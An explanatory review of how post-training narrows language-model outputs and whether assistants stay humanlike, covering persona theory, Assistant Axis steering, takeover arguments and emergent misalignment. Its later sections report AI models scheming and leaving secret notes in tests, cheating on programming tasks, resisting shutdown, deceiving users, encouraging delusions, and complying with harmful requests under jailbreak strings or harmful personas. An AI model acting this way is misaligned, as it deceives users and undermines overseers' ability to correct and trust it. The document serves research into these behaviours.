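The average changes in every row, but the spread does not always shrink. It grows in the last row because the reward favors an answer that was rare. Rewards narrow a model's answers most when they favor an answer the model already tended to give and the penalty is weak.

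A higher temperature can undo only some of these changes. At a temperature of about 6, the model in the first row would return to 60/40, although real models often write nonsense at much lower settings. No temperature would do this for the model in the third row, because it now favors B and raising the temperature can only bring it closer to 50/50.

The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it therefore prevents collapse. In practice, an answer can still become very rare. With β at 0.1, the model in the first row would give answer B about once in 33,000 tries. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a weak penalty the optimum itself is concentrated on few answers, so the training objective favors narrowing even if nobody intended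 it. Rewarding two correct answers equally does not help either, because it leaves their original odds unchanged, and a model that preferred one of them by 99 to 1 will continue to do so.

The formula also applies to differences between models. Suppose one base model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and another gives it 40 percent. If both developers reward A as in the first row, the models end up at 92 and 83 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9. If the second developer rewards B instead, the gap grows to more than 80 points. Post-training can therefore make models more or less alike, depending on whether their developers want the same thing.

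### Raters prefer familiar text

Rewards often come from human ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favor familiar text. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. If these tendencies affect ratings, a typical answer earns a higher reward than an equally good but unusual one.

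To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings. The two replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers measured how typical each reply was by the probability a base model gave it, and modelled its helpfulness rating as

reward = true quality + α × ln(original probability) + noise.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters preferred the more typical reply. But one of two equally correct replies could be clearer or better organised, which might also make it more predictable, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality.

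Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum multiplies each original probability by itself raised to the power α/β. For equally good answers, the result is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". With α at 0.57 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 2.14, and a 60/40 split becomes 70/30. This has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.47. The value of β is invented, and a smaller one would have a stronger effect.

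A preference for familiar text can thus make a model repeat itself even when raters see no difference in quality. But this bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which leaves the most probable answer the same, so it cannot explain why post-trained models guessed fewer human responses correctly. The training must also have favored answers that were not the base model's first choice, perhaps through its example answers or its rewards for quality or correctness.

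### Which stage narrows the answers

Post-training usually has several stages. Developers first train the base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then often train it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. In a last stage, they may reward the model for correct answers to problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

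Some developers release the model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure at which stage variety is lost. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this for three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues made a similar measurement for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, but only on poems. The table shows the loss at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

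| Model | Example answers | Preferred pairs | Checked answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 54 | 22 | not included | 24 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 62 | 4 | gain of 4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38 | 23 | 5 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 7 | 93 |

Training on example answers reduced variety the most in all three models that received it. Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the loss to where those answers came from. Two other models wrote Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think model after its first training stage and regained a good part of the lost variety, which suggests that broader examples can partly reverse the narrowing.

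RL-Zero was trained without the first two stages and kept nearly all its variety, but it was much less capable. It solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimated how many plausible continuations a model considers as it writes. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, training on example answers reduced this number by 42.3 percent and training on preferred pairs by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preferred pairs had the larger effect, 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for example answers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which registered its predictions in advance, found that variety fell at every stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu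 in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferred pairs reduced it. Which stage reduces variety most seems to depend on the examples and the model.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which base models give more often. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this part by measuring the loss among correct answers only. On one test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On one programming test, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing mistakes. The losses were especially large on questions about values, which have no such correct answers. Think lost 78 percent of its variety on a set of conversations that included contested topics.

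### Favorites that base models already have

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They had base models complete the sentence "Time is a ..." and got varied metaphors from Llama 3.1 8B, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start of the prompt, as if an assistant were speaking, 87 percent of the metaphors were about a river. The model was the same, so the prompt alone caused the narrowing. This fits the idea that a base model can speak as many personas and loses some variety when it speaks only as the Assistant.

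Fortier and colleagues also tested whether example answers can create a new favorite metaphor. They trained the base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already preferred, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. When it used an odd comparison, such as time to a sandwich, the model did not start using it. They conclude that example answers amplify existing favorites but do not introduce new ones.

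That conclusion holds only when the training data contains few examples of a pattern. When Fortier and colleagues repeated an odd metaphor five to seven times, the model did learn it. Real post-training uses far more examples than this experiment. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

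Changes to the model also matter when the prompt stays the same. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated probabilities. In this example, a model that always answers A has an error of 0.30.

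| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were inaccurate, but the post-trained ones were much worse. In OLMo-2, the error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Jang and colleagues also tried adding only part of the change that post-training had made to a model's parameters, and the error grew as they added more of it. Extra training does not always increase the error, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code had an error of only 0.168.

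The two sets of experiments are compatible. An assistant-like prompt can bring out favorites that a base model already has, and post-training makes those favorites stronger and permanent. Post-training can also replace them. Fortier and colleagues found that the most common metaphor for a topic sometimes differed between the base model and the assistant. Similarly, Zierahn and colleagues found that post-training moved Big Five scores towards desirable traits. This shifts the average score, whether or not the spread changes.

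### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers vary more, but the effect is often too weak. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o favored one answer by odds of more than a million to one. They calculate that turning those odds into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

Asking a model for several answers at once preserves more variety. In a method called Verbalized Sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask for five responses and the probability of each. The idea is that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied list. When Tulu 3 wrote poems, the method kept about 67 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 24 percent for ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

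| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the improvement for jokes came from asking for several at once, while asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. These ratings don't show whether the texts became as varied as texts by different people.

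Jang and colleagues compared models with people, using 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered as 100 personas, one at a time, its answers were far from the real ones, with an error of 0.46. Given the same persona and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases, even though each persona was only a set of six demographic facts and real people who share those facts often disagree. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o what share of the population would choose each option, the error fell to 0.22, so the model could estimate the variety in human opinion better than its simulated answers suggested.

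A researcher who needs an answer from each persona cannot use a list of percentages. To get more varied individual answers, Jang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36, though it works only because models react to changes that should not matter. Differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variety was not just noise.

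Developers could also change what training rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that common outcomes earn less. Training then aims to make each outcome's probability proportional to its original reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, and two equally good ones would have 50 percent each. MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, redefines the optimum to include several good answers. Neither method tries to match how much people vary. If 90 percent of people prefer one of two equally good options, a model that chooses each half the time varies more than they do.

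Training on human survey answers can bring a model's variety close to that of people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small assistants on responses to three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. They measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question are identical, which is the sum of the squared shares. This chance is 0.52 for a 60/40 split (0.36 + 0.16) and 0.85 for a 92/8 split, so a model that split 92/8 where people split 60/40 would have 1.6 times the human figure. Before training, three of the four models typically had 1.6 to 2.9 times the human figure, which means their answers varied much less than people's. With enough training data, all four came close to the human figure.

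Some models started out more varied than people on a different task, writing computer programs, and training on human solutions reduced their variation towards the human level. Assistants therefore don't always vary less than people, even after post-training.

A model with a ratio of 1 can still favour different answers from people, since 60/40 and 40/60 splits give the same figure. But training on human answers corrects which answers the model favours as well as how much they vary, because it pushes the probability of every answer towards its share among people. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the chance of a repeat differs between people and the model by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1.

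The guarantee covers only the kind of data a model has learned well, and training on small or specialised datasets can add little variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained models on teaching material written by people and found mostly limited gains in variety. The exception was feedback on essays, where the trained model used a wider range of teaching strategies but a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary. It also overused one strategy, asking questions, which appeared in 41.5 percent of its comments, compared with 27 percent of the human comments in its training data.

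## Whether learning from human text keeps models humanlike

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and one theory holds that this keeps assistants humanlike. In this view, post-training selects and adjusts a character that the base model learned from human writing. Critics reply that training produces something very unlike a person, which has only learned to write like one. Both sides accept that assistants usually sound human, but they disagree about what produces the humanlike text and what models will do in situations unlike their training.

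### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, state the theory in two parts. First, a base model learns to simulate many personas, because predicting a text often means predicting the people in it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Second, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly interact with.

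Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character. They think it makes sense to explain the Assistant's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if the model itself has none. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

The theory predicts that narrow training will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give the example answers, because each answer is evidence about that character. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

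A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is a 19th-century character rather than a modern one. If a 19th-century character uses an archaic bird name 50 percent of the time and a modern one does so 1 percent of the time, each archaic name in the training examples multiplies the odds by 50. The probability that the Assistant is a 19th-century character rises from 1 percent to 34 percent after one example and 96 percent after two. Marks and colleagues think not all post-training is updating of this kind, since models also learn some new things.

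Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can have the same effect as training it on examples. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of German answers.

These results fit the theory, but they are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. If the first model had kept to modern facts, a supporter of the theory could have said that some modern birdwatchers like old names. Predictions made before the training would be stronger evidence.

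### Traces of other characters

The Assistant sometimes describes itself as if it were human. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, so they probably come from the human characters in the training text.

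Language models also pick up traits from fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal.

Evidence also comes from models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Features that researchers find in a base model usually still work in its post-trained version. Some respond to text in which people are secretive or sarcastic, and when researchers strengthen those features, the Assistant becomes that way too. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model.

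But the features that researchers can interpret may not be typical. Marks and colleagues point out that concepts learned from human text may be easier to recognize than concepts learned later, which would make the evidence from inside models seem to support their theory more strongly than it does.

### Mistakes that people would not make

Assistants also do things that hardly anyone would. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, despite being good at mathematics. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers have found meaningless strings of words and punctuation that make models comply with harmful requests.

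Marks and colleagues argue that such cases are compatible with their theory. Suppose a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the claim is false, or may be using the digits to send a coded message. Only the coded message would show that the author was doing something other than portraying the character. Marks and colleagues think most strange mistakes come from a model that is trying to portray the Assistant but can't do it well.

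This defence makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as a model portraying its character poorly. It also means that models could behave unlike people even if the theory is true. Five of the models Meyer and colleagues tested each gave the same answer to all 300 personality items, which is unlike a person, whatever character they were portraying.

A model can also stop playing the Assistant altogether. When users asked an assistant to repeat one word many times, it eventually produced text resembling its training data. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued with computer code, apparently because the brackets looked like part of a program.

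### Whether the Assistant is all there is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They describe a range of views that differ mainly in whether anything besides a persona can pursue goals.

| View | What pursues goals | Is understanding the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the personas, which the model simulates neutrally | Yes |
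| Router | The personas, and to a limited extent a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | No |

On the router view, the least familiar of the three, a model can learn when to switch between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is lying.

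The model might also be simulating another character who plays the Assistant as an actor plays a role, or telling a story in which a helpful AI is later corrupted. In the second case, we could not tell from the Assistant's current personality how it would behave later.

The main reason to expect the Assistant persona to explain most of a model's behaviour is that a base model can already simulate agents with many different goals. Adapting one of them is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But neural networks can learn goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as they have in chess and Go. Evidence is mixed on whether post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models had trouble learning unfamiliar codes and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

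### Mapping 275 characters inside a model

If the Assistant is one of many characters, researchers should be able to find it among the others inside the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Assistant Axis* with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including humans such as a gamer and non-humans such as an oracle and a hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role.

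Lu and colleagues used another model to discard answers that were out of character. They then averaged the activations (the model's internal numbers) from a middle layer of the network over the remaining answers to get a role vector, a point in a space with thousands of axes. A role received two vectors if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes still described itself as an AI, so each model had 377 to 463 vectors.

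They then applied principal component analysis, which Plisiecki and colleagues used on questionnaires. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance between role vectors, depending on the model. That is few for a space with thousands of axes, but averaging had already removed most differences in subject and wording. In ordinary chat answers, the components of this persona space explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. A different list of roles might also need more components.

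| Component | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| First, all three models | Bard, ghost, leviathan | Evaluator, reviewer, consultant |
| Second, Qwen and Llama | Swarm, hive, egregore (a group mind) | Teenager, amateur, procrastinator |
| Second, Gemma | Chef, bartender, podcaster | Synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist |

To locate the Assistant, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations from each model's answers when it was not playing a role, then calculated

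position = (Assistant's score − lowest role's score) / (highest role's score − lowest role's score).

For example, if the roles score from −30 to 20 and the Assistant scores 18.5, its position is 48.5 / 50, or 0.97, which is 0.03 from the nearer end. The Assistant's actual distance on the first component was also 0.03, but it was much less extreme on the next nine, where the distance was 0.27 to 0.50 (0.50 is exactly in the middle).

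Part of this structure exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemma's base model and found nearly identical components. They fed the base model answers that the post-trained model had written, rather than having it play the roles itself. The result therefore shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in the same way when it reads them, but not which characters it would play on its own.

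### Moving a model away from the Assistant

Researchers can test what a direction does by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the Assistant. This axis is similar but not identical to the first component.

They first steered two base models, Gemma and Llama, with directions taken from the post-trained versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose, and more agreeable traits such as friendliness. Gemma's characters also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open. The Assistant therefore seems to be partly based on helpful human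 professionals. The shift towards agreeableness also fits the high agreeableness scores of the assistants that Shao and colleagues tested.

Next, Lu and colleagues steered post-trained models away from the Assistant. They gave the models roles such as economist or debugger. Models usually describe themselves as AIs when playing these roles. When playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With more steering, it called itself C-17 and prayed to a god of code.

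Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on non-human identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. At the strongest settings, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

These results are weak evidence that there are only more characters behind the Assistant. The direction opposite the Assistant on the Assistant Axis points towards the average of the roles, so steering a model that way is likely to produce another character and would probably not reveal goals that belong to no character.

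The experiments are better evidence that characters strongly influence behaviour. When prompts assigned the models harmful personas, 65 to 89 percent of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of request without a persona. Lu and colleagues then set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis, using the rule

new activations = old activations − *v* × min(*p* − τ, 0),

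where *v* is the axis, *p* is how far the activations lie along it, and τ (tau) is the minimum. If τ is 5 and *p* is 3, the second term is −2*v*, so the rule adds two units of the axis and raises *p* to 5. If *p* is 7, nothing changes. Applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, the rule reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

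Distance from the Assistant does not determine which character a model takes on. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but a model that had played a demon was more likely to give harmful answers afterwards. Models also drifted away from the Assistant without being assigned a role, especially in simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness.

All three models are open, and none used step-by-step reasoning in these tests, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

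### Human text contains more than people

Even if the persona selection model is correct, it only limits language models to characters that people can write about. These include ghosts, gods, swarms and talking machines, and many are unlike any real person.

This helps explain some earlier findings. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they claim an inner life, whereas hardly any people deny having feelings. But machines that deny having feelings are common in science fiction, so a model can fall outside the range of real people while staying within the range of human writing.

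Some desirable traits may be rare even in fiction. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with having no lasting memory and with being turned off, and coordinating with many copies of oneself. They suggest writing stories about AI systems with these traits and adding the stories to the training text. A model trained this way would still learn its character from text, but it would differ from people in ways its developers intended.

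Post-training could also make a trait more extreme than it is in any character in the training text. In the theory, post-training refines a character as well as selecting one, and there is no precise limit on how far that refinement can go.

### The space of possible minds

Critics of the idea that AI will be humanlike often start by pointing out that many kinds of mind are possible. In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited scholars to describe "the space of possible minds", which would include the minds of other animals, extraterrestrial life and machines (*Conscious exotica*, RealClearBooks, 2020).

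In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, draws all humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, because they share the same brain architecture. Around the dot are minds smarter than humans but still recognisably people, then whatever those minds might become, and then all other possible minds. "Artificial intelligence" could refer to almost anything on this map, so Yudkowsky argues that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

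He also warns against claims about all minds. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind's design, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible designs, and any one of them could make such a claim false.

But the number of possible minds does not show which ones people will build. Nearly every possible arrangement of coloured pixels looks like random noise, yet cameras hardly ever produce such pictures. A commenter on MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* similarly distinguished all possible AI systems from those that people could invent in the near future. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects real systems to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn from human text. The size of that space therefore shows that AI does not have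 to be humanlike, but not that AI trained on human writing will be alien.

### Predicting people without resembling them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that even training on human text gives little reason to expect a humanlike mind. ("GPT" here means a language model trained to predict text.) His main point is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,051, 83, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting what follows 8,051 has to find the factors.

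Yudkowsky argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being one, so it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as people do. For example, someone making up a nonsense word can choose anything, but a predictor has to work out which word that person will choose. And an actress who could predict a person's every mistake could play them perfectly without being prone to the same mistakes herself.

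This argument is about how a model works inside, so the model's output could still look human. A perfect predictor of human text would write exactly as people do, whatever was happening inside it. Internal differences from people could matter once developers reward something other than accurate prediction, because the model might then use its abilities in ways that no person would.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also objected that training a model to predict data does not determine what kind of system results. One of them cited the writer janus, who calls any model trained this way a "simulator" because people can use its predictions to generate new examples. By that definition, a model can be both a predictor and a simulator. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors too, because brains predict what their senses will report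 next. In reply to critics, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of his claim, that nothing about the prediction task limits a model's ability to the human level. That reading leaves open whether the model's values would be humanlike.

### Strange drives behind friendly answers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to motives in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they suggest that training gives models a mixture of strange drives that usually happen to produce helpful behaviour. They compare this with human evolution, where early humans' desires led them to have children, but later humans with similar desires invented birth control. A model's drives could likewise lead to very different behaviour in new circumstances.

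Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and left itself secret notes in tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, even though it could explain why this is harmful. They also list odder behaviour, such as conversations between models that turned into gibberish, and a model that repeatedly walled in Minecraft players to protect them.

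Many of these examples fit the persona selection model equally well, because people and fictional characters also scheme, cheat and flatter. Models have also described having hunger pangs or taking a holiday with an ex-wife. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this inhuman, whereas Marks and colleagues treat such claims as evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters. The gibberish and the walled-in players are harder to explain as a character's behavior, though they could reflect a lack of ability rather than a strange drive.

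Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model does not become a sea captain by playing one, so it may not become kind by playing a kind assistant. Supporters of the persona selection model can accept this, because they distinguish the Assistant character from the model that plays it. The two sides disagree about whether the model has goals of its own that could override the character's.

### Carlsmith's reply

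Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that current methods will produce AI with strange drives, that what such an AI most wants would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over the world to get it. Carlsmith accepts some of this argument but not its conclusion.

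Carlsmith first questions how strange models' drives will be. Models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so later training can build on them. Evolution could not do the same with genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. He also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He thinks that if bad behaviour in unusual cases is evidence of alien drives, good behaviour in such cases is evidence against them. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly pursued goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task.

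Carlsmith also argues that a complicated mechanism does not prove that a model's mind is alien. Human behaviour comes from complicated processes too, so he thinks models and people should be compared by their patterns of behaviour. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that current models' motives are strange, and he is disturbed by some of the reasoning they wrote in tests of scheming.

Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives need not be catastrophic. Developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he expects this to leave more room for error than building one whose values they would trust to run the world. Image classifiers, for example, can be fooled by pictures that would not fool a person, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats.

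Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If the two concepts agreed in 99.9 percent of cases, they would disagree in 1,000 of every million decisions. That might do little harm if those cases were trivial, but an AI that wanted something honesty forbids might search for the cases where schmonesty allows it. Carlsmith discusses this kind of problem and notes that an AI could look for loopholes in humanlike rules too.

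His argument is therefore mostly about safety. If he is right, a model could be useful and fairly safe even if its motives fell outside the human range, so good behaviour alone would not show that its motives are humanlike.

### Observations that could separate the two views

Everyday helpfulness fits both views, so one place to look for evidence is text that a model writes outside the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than reply to, an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent.

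Across 50 versions of this test, the post-trained model favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model was usually close to even. A strictly neutral simulator should not favor either side of a fair coin. But the result does not show that the model has alien goals, because the Assistant would prefer the same outcomes, and its preferences may also affect other text the model writes. Stronger evidence of a separate goal would be a consistent preference, across many kinds of text, for something that neither the Assistant nor any likely character wants. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models usually write like base models outside conversations. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, and it continued as if the request were part of a computer file.

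Another test is whether strange behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, as it should if it occurs because models portray the Assistant poorly. Limited ability is a less convincing explanation if a model can easily recognise and avoid a behaviour but still does it. ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions may be such a case, although Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the model might lose access to the relevant knowledge during a long conversation.

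Researchers could also test whether patterns in human text predict how models generalise from training on a narrow behaviour. Before training, they could measure which other traits accompany that behaviour in human text, then predict how the model will change. The persona selection model would gain support if the predictions held for behaviours chosen in advance, and lose support if models repeatedly changed in ways unrelated to any pattern in the text. Researchers would also need to choose the unusual situations beforehand and report good behaviour as well as bad, to avoid counting only the alarming cases.

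Measuring a model's internal activations could help when its behaviour is ambiguous. In the example of Alice and Bob, the answers about the Olympics might be identical whether Alice lies or Bob takes over, but the activations might match different role vectors in the two cases. If researchers could stop a strange behaviour by suppressing features for known character traits, that would suggest a persona was responsible. Failing to stop it would be weaker evidence of an alien drive, since the researchers might have missed the relevant feature.

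None of these tests would show whether a model's character lies within the range of real people. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant with roles that models played, such as ghosts and bards, so they could not say how unusual it would be among people. A researcher could have many real people answer the same 240 questions, feed their answers to the model, and calculate a vector for each person. If many people scored as high as the Assistant on the first component, its position would be ordinary among people even though it is extreme among the roles.

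## What moves models away from the human range

A model that learned from human text can play many characters, and later training or conversations can change which one it plays. Researchers have studied four causes of these changes: extra training on a narrow task, rewards for results, training on text that another model wrote, and contact between copies of a model. A change may only move the model to another part of the human range, as when a polite assistant starts behaving like a swindler. The model leaves that range if a trait becomes more extreme than in any person, or if its traits combine or change with the situation in ways that people's do not.

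### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

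When the users in the examples asked for the flawed code for a security course, most of the harm disappeared, although the code was nearly identical. The persona selection model explains this well. Somebody who secretly puts flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, but a teacher who does it on request is not, so the two sets of examples suggest different characters.

Evidence from inside models supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave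 better. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that strengthening one such feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful training. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This type of character is therefore familiar, but more from fiction than from real life. When Wang and colleagues strengthened their main feature, GPT-4o wrote like a comically evil character, and even very harmful people seldom talk that way.

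Nadaf found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Removing it from the model's activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the untrained model raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. But removing it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf started from an assistant, not a base model, so the structure could have come from earlier post-training rather than from human text.

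### Dark traits in people and models

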